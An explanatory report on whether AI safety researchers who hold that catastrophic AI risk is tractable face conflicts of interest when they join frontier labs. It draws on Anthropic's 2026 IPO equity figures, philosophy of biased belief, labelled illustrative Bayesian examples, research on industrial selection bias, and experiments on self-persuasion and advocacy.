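# Conflicts of interest when AI risk moderates take jobs at frontier labs

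## The dispute, the people and the money involved

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of their researchers believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Many of these researchers work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. They usually choose to do this work at a lab because they hold a tractability view, the belief that catastrophic AI risk is real but that people can reduce it through work they are able to do. This report calls researchers who hold this view "moderates". Moderates disagree with people who think the danger is imaginary and with people who think only halting development will remove it.

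Suppose a researcher has argued for years, from outside the industry, that AI risk is serious but manageable, and then takes a job at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith, who both wrote about AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later made moves of this general kind. Anthropic's value depends on continuing to build AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus that the company filed before selling shares to the public. On that reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. The researcher therefore has a financial interest in a project that a more pessimistic view of the risk would be a reason to slow or stop. The dispute is about what others should make of that interest.

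The dispute intensified in November 2026, when the shares went on sale. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that some prominent AI safety figures once friendly to Anthropic had openly broken with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants to make labs compete on safety by showing that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Both sides agree that the danger exists, since Anthropic warned its own investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

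Critics also worry that the moderates' message could do harm even if every moderate is sincere. If respected researchers say that ordinary effort will probably be enough, governments and the public may grow complacent, and each lab gets an excuse to race because careful people ought to build advanced AI first.

### What a conflict of interest is

In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgment about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". His definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which the term is often an accusation. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, and the secondary interest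 is typically money. For a safety researcher at a lab, the primary interest is judging the risk correctly and reducing it, and the secondary interests include salary and shares.

The words "tends to" are important. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) explains that a conflict is a kind of circumstance that experience has shown to be risky, and that it exists whether or not it sways the person in it. If money does distort the person's judgment, Thompson calls that "the victory of the wrong interest". Reading a researcher's employment contract can therefore show whether they have a conflict of interest, but a claim that they are biased needs other evidence.

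Professionals often object that they would never let money affect their decisions. Thompson thinks this misses the point, because a rule about conflicts of interest implies nothing about any one person's motives. Investigating motives case by case would be intrusive and would usually fail, because most decisions involve several considerations and people do not always know which ones moved them.

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the experiments and distinguished two kinds of goal. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer and tends to choose the methods that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and tends to choose the methods most likely to yield it. The person with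 a directional goal searches memory for facts and rules that support the answer and assembles them into a case that could persuade a neutral observer. A student who hopes to do well, for example, may recall past successes more readily than past failures. This produces an "illusion of objectivity", in which the reasoning feels fair because the person does not see that wanting a different answer would have brought other facts to mind, perhaps enough to justify the opposite conclusion.

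Sincerity is therefore weak evidence that someone is unbiased. But Kunda also argued that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that they often have to accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. How much reason permits must depend on the subject. Nobody has yet seen how attempts to control an AI far more capable than its makers turn out, so the evidence on tractability is indirect and leaves both optimists and pessimists a lot of room to believe what they want.

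Kunda also recorded an objection from the 1970s, when psychologists pointed out that people may draw self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions fit what they already believed. A moderate at a lab who finds a new safety result encouraging might be influenced by the value of their shares, or might just be interpreting the result according to a view they have held for ten years. These look much the same from the outside.

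### Three readings of the same move

Many critics see motivated reasoning when AI risk moderates take jobs at frontier labs. People who believe that ordinary technical work can reduce the danger can take interesting, prestigious and very well-paid jobs doing that work, while those who believe the labs should stop mostly cannot. The critics say this is reason to suspect that career incentives helped produce the moderates' belief. Their suspicion doesn't imply that anyone is lying or changed their mind after being hired, since the hope of a job can shape a person's views well before they apply.

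Lab staff could come to differ from everyone else in two ways. A selection effect is a difference that comes from who joins a lab. Optimists, for example, may be keener to join. An employment effect is a change in what people believe or say caused by holding the job. Either effect, or both, could produce a gap in optimism between insiders and outsiders, and either could involve motivated reasoning.

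Defenders see joining a lab as a legitimate way to test the view that AI risk is tractable. That view implies that certain kinds of work will make AI systems safer, and the labs have the systems, computing power and authority to put a method into practice. A researcher who claimed the work could succeed but refused to go where it can be tried could be criticized for not acting on that belief. Defenders therefore expect researchers who sincerely hold the view to take these jobs, and what those researchers learn inside may well prove them wrong.

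Still others hold that taking a job at a lab has no bearing on whether a moderate's view is true. They argue that whether people can control advanced AI depends on the AI, the available methods and how institutions behave, not on where moderates work. An author's share options do not make an argument for tractability faulty, and if the argument does have a faulty step, a critic can point to it.

These readings mostly address different questions. The charge of motivated reasoning concerns why the researcher holds a belief, the defence of joining as a test concerns how anyone could check it, and the claim of irrelevance concerns whether it is true. All three can be partly right about the same researcher. The prospect of a good job may have drawn the researcher to optimism, the researcher may then run relevant experiments, and the belief may be true or false regardless.

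They do conflict at some points. If motivated reasoning is strong, it will also affect how the researcher interprets the results of the test, so the defenders need someone other than the researcher to judge them. And the claim of irrelevance is most useful to people who can check the arguments themselves. Thompson considered a version of it from doctors who wanted to be judged on their decisions, without regard to their finances. Thompson answered that many of the people affected by a professional decision cannot judge it, and that those who are competent to do so may not be able to until the damage is done. A legislator who must rely on a safety researcher's word therefore has a reason to ask about the researcher's shares, while a fellow specialist who has the data may not.

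How much the job alone should change such a person's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A ratio of one means the observation does not help distinguish the hypotheses.

### The money

Lab employees receive much of their pay as equity (shares or rights to shares in the employer). Equity usually vests, meaning that employees earn it in instalments by staying, and those who leave early normally forfeit the rest. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, so its holder gains whatever the share is worth above that price.

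Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Technology companies including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price.

The filings also show that employees had around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other equity awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At $83 a share, the options are worth roughly $144 billion after the cost of exercising them, and the other awards a little over $91 billion. The total of about $235 billion is close to the $232 billion reported by Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, which is spread across 5,300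 employees, or about $44 million each.

That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, let alone a recent recruit. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. If the first figure is right, the median is near $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean. The average option price of $2.91 presumably reflects grants made when the company was worth far less, and a moderate who joined in 2026 will not have had those terms. Still, by the estimates Cameron cites, nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper.

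The paper value of the stakes changes quickly. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the shares opened at $111.50, closed their first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price. That works out at about $120. If the average stake followed the share price, it grew by about $17 million in those eleven days.

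Fore reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. So even an employee who wants to end the conflict of interest will be judging new models for months while most of that wealth is tied to the company.

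Giving the money away only partly removes the conflict of interest. Canelakes reported that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share that a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee who pledges $1 million of stock sends $4 million to charity at the current price, but only $2 million if the price halves before the charity can sell. The donor gives up the personal gain on those shares but still has a reason to want the price high, and the match makes that reason stronger. The reason may be admirable, and Thompson allows that most secondary interests are legitimate, even desirable, but it has nothing to do with whether a given model is safe.

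Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock. At $95 a share, Anthropic's match would add roughly $53 billion. The two figures are consistent only if about two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-for-one match. The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, though Anthropic describes those promises in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

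Anthropic already treats money as a reason for caution in one part of its structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, intended to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", that generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. Employees get a special class of stock with votes on certain limited matters. The founders and employees have a great deal of money at stake, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that they can overrule the trust if they act together.

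Thompson argues that conflicts of interest vary in severity. Undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows relative to ordinary income in the profession, as the relationship gets longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion. The potential harm is greater when the decision has wider reach or when fewer independent people can review it. Almost everyone with lab equity has a large secondary interest and a close relationship with the lab, but their discretion varies much more. An engineer who runs a fixed set of safety tests has a milder conflict than an executive with the same shareholding who decides whether the results are good enough for release.

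Thompson also accepts that living with a conflict may sometimes be necessary. The scientist who discovered and patented a treatment may be the only person able to help design a valid trial of it. Defenders of joining a lab can make a similar argument, since few outsiders have comparable access to the newest models. But Thompson warns that managing a conflict "turns into simply permitting" it unless somebody independent monitors it.

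### Stakes other than money

Rule-makers concentrate on money because they can measure it. Thompson states that money is no more corrupting than other interests, such as professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues.

A researcher at a lab has most of these, and selling every share would remove none of them. Colleagues become friends, and the researcher hears their opinions every day. At Anthropic the ties are often older, since most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported, and falling out with the company can mean falling out with one's oldest professional circle. Working at one of the few places that are building the technology also brings status. Identity matters too, because a person who has defended the decision to join, in public and to sceptical friends, would find it painful to conclude that it was a mistake. The researcher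 also has access to unreleased models, computing power and internal discussions, and would lose most of it on leaving.

Critics outside the labs have similar non-financial interests. Some have built their reputations on the claim that the labs cannot make AI safe, and have colleagues and donors who agree with them. They would lose standing if the moderates turned out to be right, though few have as much as $10 million at stake.

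## What taking the job does and does not show about a view

Showing that people on both sides have something to gain doesn't refute either side. Someone who rejects a claim because of how people came to believe it commits the genetic fallacy. Accepting a claim because someone gave up a fortune for it is the same mistake.

An ad hominem is an argument that attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* summarizes the usual textbook account, in which a "circumstantial" ad hominem alleges that an opponent's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), instead uses the term for the charge that what people argue clashes with how they live, as when a child tells a parent who warns against smoking, "You smoke yourself." Krabbe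 and Walton's *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993) calls the charge about money the bias type. It points out that the two types are almost opposites, because Walton's circumstantial type complains that a person's position doesn't fit their circumstances, while the bias type complains that it fits too well.

Lab researchers are open to both circumstantial and bias attacks. "You think this could kill everyone, and you help build it" is circumstantial in Walton's sense, while "you think it will be fine because you own the shares" alleges bias. Krabbe and Walton illustrate the resulting dilemma with Wilma, who sits on the board of a coal company and joins a discussion of acid rain. If she plays the problem down, critics can call her biased, and if she calls it serious, they can ask why she works for a polluter. Krabbe and Walton conclude that such attacks can be fair, but only shift a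 burden onto the speaker, who must have some way to meet it. Wilma could cite an investigation by an independent agency, and a moderate at Anthropic could cite results that outsiders have reproduced.

Whether the attack is fair depends largely on the conclusion the critic draws. Walton suggests asking whether the person's argument relies on their credibility, and whether the critic is questioning that credibility or calling the claim false. A child may be right to doubt the sincerity of a parent who smokes but warns against it. The child would be wrong to decide that the case against smoking is therefore worthless, because the parent's habit doesn't change what smoke does to lungs.

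### When the speaker matters

In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, Aikin (2025) separates testimony, where the speaker's say-so is the only support for a claim, from argument, where the speaker gives reasons that anyone can examine. To rely on testimony, the listener needs to know that the speaker is competent, sincere and fair. A conflict of interest casts doubt on the speaker's fairness, so the listener should look for corroboration before accepting the claim. The listener doesn't need to trust the speaker in this way to assess an argument.

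Aikin allows some exceptions, which matter a great deal here because one more fact can defeat many good arguments. Young people carrying book bags on a college campus are probably students, but not if they are wearing visitor badges. Most evidence about AI safety has this form. Suppose a lab researcher reports that a new model behaved well on forty tests. That is a good reason for some confidence, unless the team ran sixty tests and left out the other twenty. The reader can check whether the forty tests support the conclusion but has to trust the researcher not to have left any out.

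Aikin's other exception concerns people whose stakes differ from those of everyone else affected. Someone who gains if a policy goes ahead, and doesn't suffer if it fails, may settle for a case that merely looks plausible. This only partly fits lab researchers. They would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but they hold equity whose gains outsiders don't share.

How much readers should discount a researcher's claims therefore depends on the claim. Readers can test a published method that works on freely available models, so they hardly need to trust its inventor. They need a lot of trust to accept the same researcher's remark that unreleased models look reassuring.

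Critics can also turn a suspicion about motives into an objection that others can check without knowing what anyone earned. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former OpenAI employee, accuses people inside AI companies of "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without their work. Part of the accusation is psychological, that the future could go so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which a favoured project helps. But the essay also disputes a particular argument. Some safety researchers defended speeding up one ingredient of AI progress by arguing that it would otherwise arrive later in a more dangerous rush. That defence works only if something else holds progress back in the meantime. According to the essay, people used it for algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, which leaves very little to hold progress back.

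### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

Moderates can also ask themselves whether they should be less confident in a view if they hold it partly because they wanted the job.

What causes a belief is sometimes also a reason to hold it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with the belief that a friend, Tom, has a baby boy. Remembering that the child's name is Owen both causes the belief and supports it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Similarly, what a researcher at a lab sees in an unreleased model may both cause and justify greater optimism, whereas the value of the researcher's shares can cause it without justifying it.

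Philosophers call a cause of the second kind an irrelevant influence. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later realized that Oxford students of that generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing. It can't be right to abandon every belief with a history like that, because almost all beliefs have one. But we can't always ignore the history, since anyone who learned that a hypnotist had given them a belief ought to doubt it.

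White's answer, as Vavova reports it, is that the worry is really about disagreement. Cohen should be troubled that equally able people disagree with him, and the story about graduate school gives him no further reason for doubt. Vavova replies that an irrelevant influence can undermine a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population into a belief, everyone would agree, but anyone who learned of the brainwashing would still have reason to doubt it. On White's account, an optimist at a lab should worry about the able pessimists outside it. On Vavova's account, the optimist may also have reason to worry about the salary's influence, and that worry could remain even if all the pessimists changed their minds or took lab jobs themselves.

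Vavova's own test is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken, where "independent" means setting aside the belief and the arguments for it. The test comes from an imagined experiment. You watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for the chronically ill, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to misread the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably conclude that you were in the unprimed half because pet therapy works, since that reasoning relies on the belief in question.

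Under the principle, a moderate can't say, "My shares would only have misled me if AI risk were intractable, and it isn't." A critic also needs evidence that this kind of reward tends to distort this kind of judgment, because the bare possibility of bias applies to everyone about everything. Vavova rejects a stricter principle, which would have people give up any belief unless they could independently show that they were reliable. White is also suspicious of that principle, since it leads to doubting nearly everything.

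A moderate may have independent evidence on the other side. In one of Vavova's variations, Cohen has reason to think that Harvard students were more easily swayed by a charismatic teacher, so he can keep his Oxford belief. A moderate could similarly say that lab staff have seen the newest systems and outsiders haven't, which is true whether or not the risk is tractable. The critic can answer that lab staff also have more money at stake, which is equally independent of that question. If insiders and outsiders disagree, at least one group is mistaken, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

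Some people will be worried but won't have enough reason to change their minds. Yarandi calls these "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* and argues that they can still give a person a practical reason to act. A moderate in this position could sensibly ask someone without lab equity to review the argument.

### What the move reveals about the person

The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate how much an observer should infer about a person's views from their taking the job. Nobody has measured the real values.

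Suppose 1,000 researchers say that AI risk is tractable, and the wish for a good career was a major cause of that belief for 300 of them. Those 300 have what we will call motivated beliefs, though they need not be lying, and the other 700 have sincere ones. Suppose also that a researcher joins a lab with probability 0.6 if the belief is motivated and 0.4 if it is sincere. Then 180 researchers with motivated beliefs and 280 with sincere beliefs join, so about 39% of the 460 who join have motivated beliefs. Learning that someone took the job should therefore raise an observer's probability that the person's belief is motivated from 0.30 to about 0.39.

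That is a small change, because many sincere moderates take the job too. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. A critic who thinks taking the job is stronger evidence than this has to argue, against the defenders, that most sincere moderates would not take it.

An observer can learn more from whether recruits' views change after they join. Suppose half of the recruits with motivated beliefs become more optimistic after joining, and only a fifth of the sincere ones do. That is 90 people from the first group and 56 from the second, so about 62% of those who became more optimistic have motivated beliefs. If a recruit doesn't become more optimistic, the probability that their beliefs are motivated falls to about 29%, slightly below where it started.

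But working at a lab also gives people information, and if that information is encouraging, sincere recruits will become more optimistic too. If their probability of doing so rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 112 of them become more optimistic, and the 90 with motivated beliefs are then about 45% of everyone who did. A critic and a defender could therefore agree about everything that happened in a person's career and still disagree about whether that person's optimism was probably motivated, only because they disagree about what a fair-minded person would have learned at the lab.

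The result also depends on the starting estimate. Under the less generous assumption about inside information, someone who initially thinks that only 10% of these beliefs are motivated will reach about 29% after seeing the person join and grow more optimistic. Friends of the researcher will often start near 10% and strangers higher, which may be one reason these arguments go so badly.

### What an interested expert's word is worth

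This arithmetic does not address whether AI risk is tractable. Suppose a listener cannot check whether it is, and assigns a probability of 0.5. The listener then hears from an expert.

An independent expert calls a risk tractable 80% of the time when it is and 30% of the time when it is not. For an expert with a stake in the answer, the figures are 95% and 70%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7 for the independent expert and 1.4 for the one with a stake. The table gives the listener's probability that the risk is tractable after hearing each expert.

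| What the expert says | Independent expert | Interested expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Tractable" | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| "Not tractable" | 0.22 | 0.14 |

In this model, reassurance from the interested expert is weaker evidence than reassurance from the independent one, but it still slightly raises the listener's confidence. Even an expert who said "tractable" 95% of the time regardless of the facts would leave that confidence at 0.5. It would fall below 0.5 only if the expert were more likely to say "tractable" when it was false than when it was true. This could happen if, say, a company reassured people only when it was in trouble, but a critic who thinks so needs more evidence than the fact that the speaker owns shares.

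A warning from the interested expert is stronger evidence than a warning from the independent one. Lawyers call such a warning a statement against interest. If the risk is tractable, the interested expert gives a false warning only 5% of the time, so the listener has little reason to dismiss a warning as an ordinary error. But such warnings are rare. Overall, this expert says "tractable", the less informative answer, about 83% of the time.

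A long list of lab employees who share a view should persuade the listener less than its length suggests. If three interested experts all said "tractable" and made their errors separately, they would bring the listener's probability to about 0.71, nearly as far as one independent expert would alone. But colleagues who hold the same stock and read the same internal documents may together provide little more evidence than one of them would.

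Statements against interest have limits too. Resigning and giving up unvested shares is good evidence that a researcher is sincere, but the researcher could still be wrong about the AI.

### Bias without a biased researcher

The examples so far are of individual researchers, but a field can lean in one direction even if no one in it has changed their mind.

Imagine 100 optimists and 100 pessimists about tractability, all equally able. The labs hire 60 of the optimists and 20 of the pessimists, perhaps because more optimists apply. A survey would then find that optimists make up 75% of lab staff but 33% of the 120 people outside. Someone could easily mistake this gap of 42 percentage points for an effect of working at a lab, even though nobody has changed their mind.

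Suppose next that each person at a lab publishes three times as much as each person outside, because labs have more computing power and staff. The optimists then produce 220 papers for every 140 by pessimists, or 61% of the total. Someone who learned about the field from its papers would think most researchers were optimists, even though the field is split evenly. If the next 200 researchers adopt views in proportion to the papers they read, 61% will start out as optimists. If the labs then hire from them at the same rates as before, optimists will write about 71% of that generation's papers.

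Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, studied a mechanism of this kind and described a historical example. Irregular heartbeats came before most heart attacks, so some cardiologists thought that drugs to suppress them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might sometimes make the irregularity worse, and the Harvard group judged drugs by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks, while a study of survival took years. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled the contracts. The quick measure became standard, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989 the investigators in a large randomized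 trial reported that the drugs raised the death rate. By one estimate that Holman and Bruner cite, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth used the same methods before and after the funding. Many industry-funded researchers also took leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which would be surprising if the companies had corrupted them. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not need to change anyone's mind as long as researchers disagreed about methods, the system rewarded productive people, and the companies were free to choose whom to fund.

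Readers might still suspect that the money influenced the researchers unconsciously. To rule that out, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which funding pays for extra trials but has no effect on what a researcher believes. Twenty simulated researchers compare giving a drug with withholding it. Withholding it is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45%. In each round, the researchers test whichever option they currently think is better, then update their beliefs by the rules of probability, using their own results and those of their contacts. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better to some of them than it is. The company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. Occasionally a researcher leaves the field, and their replacement is more likely to learn the methods of a productive researcher than of an unproductive one.

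Company funding made these communities less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding had a larger effect. The effect disappeared when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no methods to choose between. An independent funder who backed the most productive researchers did further harm, since many of them were productive because of the company's funding. An independent funder who ignored company-paid work when judging applicants helped considerably.

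The simulated company knows from the start how each researcher's method will turn out, which no real company does. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, regard this as an important weakness and built a version in which the company has to learn from results as they come in. The company could still lead the field to the wrong conclusion, and did so more easily when methods were more varied. They also found that a funder who gave out money at random seemed to counteract the bias. They think this kind of selection could help explain why industry-funded drug trials tend to favour the sponsor even when the methods pass the usual quality checks.

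AI safety seems to meet all three of Holman and Bruner's conditions. Researchers disagree about methods, especially about how much experiments on today's models can reveal about far more capable ones. Those who get results gain influence. The labs decide whom to hire and who may study their unreleased systems. By one rough estimate from a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, more than half of the field's talent works at frontier labs. The estimate weights people by ability, so it is a judgment that a headcount couldn't confirm. If it is even roughly right, the labs employ a larger share of the field than the 40% in the example above.

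The comparison with cardiology is imperfect. A lab may hire for engineering skill without considering how optimistic candidates are, although it would still select optimists if skill and optimism go together. Labs also employ some people who are very worried. More seriously, cardiologists could eventually count deaths, whereas AI researchers can't wait for a catastrophe to test their methods. If their field had drifted towards the wrong methods, they would have to notice from weaker evidence.

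Selection also limits what a moderate can prove by pointing to their record. "I thought this for ten years before I joined" is a good answer to the charge that the job changed their mind. But funding didn't change the researchers' minds in Holman and Bruner's simulation either, and the field still went wrong.

### Which way the interest points

The calculations about the interested expert assumed that labs gain when people think the risk is tractable. Some critics believe labs gain from fear instead. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks predictions of disaster bring press coverage and impress investors. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, accuses the companies of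 orchestrating a panic to invite regulation that protects existing power structures rather than the public.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that all these stories are "clearly false" and would make incredibly dumb corporate plots. Alexander writes that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned, and that the company leaders who now give the warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. The timing is good evidence that the leaders didn't invent their fears to sell a product. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that investors and journalists favoured founders who already talked that way. The point about independent experts is stronger, because it gives people a reason to take the danger seriously without trusting the labs at all.

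The dispute affects how much weight a statement against interest deserves, because a listener can only recognize one by knowing which view the interest favours. Suppose the listener is still 80% sure that the expert's stake favours "tractable", but allows a 20% chance that it favours "not tractable" just as strongly. A warning from this expert now lowers the listener's probability of "tractable" from 0.50 to about 0.30, rather than to 0.14 as before. This modest doubt about the direction of the bias is enough to make the warning weaker evidence than the same warning from the independent expert.

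For moderates, though, the direction of the incentive is clearer than this suggests. The stories about sales pitches and regulation concern how dangerous AI is, not how tractable the danger is. It is hard to see how a lab would profit if the public believed that nobody, including the lab, could make AI safe. A lab would probably prefer the public to believe that AI is extremely powerful and that careful companies can handle it, which is close to what moderates think. So even a listener who can't settle whether labs profit from fear has reason to discount a lab employee's assurance that the danger is tractable, and to take notice if the employee says the lab can't solve the problem.

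### What pessimists have at stake

A pessimist who earns a living by warning that the labs can't succeed is also an interested expert. If their bias mirrors the lab expert's, they say "not tractable" 95% of the time when the risk is not tractable and 70% of the time when it is. Hearing them say it lowers the listener's probability that the risk is tractable only from 0.50 to 0.42. If the same pessimist concedes that the risk looks tractable, that probability should rise from 0.50 to 0.86.

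The corresponding charge against pessimists is probably too harsh on most of them, since their financial stakes are far smaller. Many also have an incentive to change their minds, because an able researcher who concluded that lab work was worthwhile could apply for one of the best-paid jobs in the world. Continuing to refuse is therefore some evidence of sincerity, though much weaker evidence for someone the labs wouldn't hire.

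But a campaigner who changed sides could lose colleagues and friends. A group that campaigns for a halt will also hire people who think a halt is necessary. Holman and Bruner's mechanism applies here too, since it requires only a funder with preferences and a field with varied views, though the labs can pay for more people and more research.

Hiring by the labs can also mislead the people left outside. In the example with 200 researchers, the field is evenly divided, but two thirds of those who remain outside are pessimists because the labs have hired most of the optimists. A pessimist who asks colleagues will find that most of them agree, and may take this for the independent judgment of people without a stake, even though part of the agreement is a result of the hiring.

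Aikin warns that people tend to overrate the relevance of a personal attack when it hurts their opponents and underrate it when it hurts their friends. One precaution is to decide, before hearing an expert's view, how much to discount it for a large shareholding or a career in campaigning. This makes it harder to adjust the discount afterwards to suit the conclusion.

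## Experiments on whether a financial stake changes belief

Lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards the side that hired them. This does not establish that working for a client changes what a lawyer believes because, as Spamann (2024) notes, lawyers choose which side to work for. Comparisons of lab staff with outsiders have the same flaw. Experimenters can avoid it by assigning people to a side at random. The two groups then have similar views, on average, before they learn their side, so if their beliefs differ afterwards, the assignment probably caused the difference.

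### Being given a side

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Autor (2006) describes the set-up in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Participants worked in pairs on a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before bargaining over a settlement, they guessed what the judge in the real case had awarded, and earned a $1 bonus if they were within $5,000 of the award. In the bargaining, the driver started with $10 and gave up $1 for every $10,000 in the settlement.

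In an experiment with 94 participants, pairs took opposing sides in a legal case. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony. Others learned them only after they had read it, guessed the judge's award and decided what would be fair. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele calculate in *Self-Persuasion* (2021) that learning the roles first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,500, which is large compared with the judge's actual award of $30,560.

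Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. The effects on the two measures of belief were about half their original size. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well the data fit rival hypotheses, put most of the weight on there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner attribute this to how much the effect had shrunk, and still call the replication a success. A cautious reader might accept the direction of the effect but distrust the original estimate of its size.

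Schwardmann and colleagues ran their own test outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions with 473 debaters from 58 countries. The organizers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion, on subjects such as free movement in the European Union, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked how likely factual statements were to be true and paid for accurate answers. Debaters assigned to propose the motion rated statements that supported it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing for the same motion in other rooms would win, so their confidence did not come only from faith in their own speaking.

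The debaters then spent an hour hearing the other side. Afterwards, the gap on facts was about 5 points and the gap in confidence about 8. The debaters had listened, since those who took part online could name more opposing arguments than before. Most of the gap on facts remained when the researchers asked online debaters again at the end of the preliminary rounds.

The standardized effects on debaters were about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. The figure is closer to 28% for the two measures of belief alone, without donations to charities, which hardly changed before the debates. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that the earlier effects were larger because journals favoured large effects and laboratory experimenters picked topics with plenty of room for bias.

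The difference in size matters for the dispute about moderates. Suppose one researcher puts the probability that AI risk is tractable at 80% and another at 30%. Self-persuasion as large as the debaters' would account for about 7 of those 50 points, while an effect as large as the laboratory average would account for roughly 26.

### Money and loyalty

Wanting to win was enough to change the debaters' beliefs, even though they had no money at stake. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tried to find out how much a financial stake adds to this effect in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

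In one experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four on the sale of a company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first wrote reports that both the buyer and the seller could see. They then gave valuations that only the experimenter saw, and could earn $3 by coming within $3 million of a valuation by a panel of professors, so agents who had exaggerated in their reports had a reason to stop. The panel valued the company at $14 million, but the sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

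Some agents received a flat $9, others earned more if their client got a good price, and a third group could get up to $10 in future business from the client. The bias in the agents' private valuations did not differ significantly between the three groups. Agents on the flat fee gained nothing from a high or low price, but their valuations still favoured their client. The 56 agents were spread over six combinations of side and pay, with only about nine people in each, so Moore and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

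In another experiment, every agent got $9, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The two sides' agents still ended up about $5 million apart. Spending a few minutes getting to know the client made no clear difference. Agents who never met their client seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

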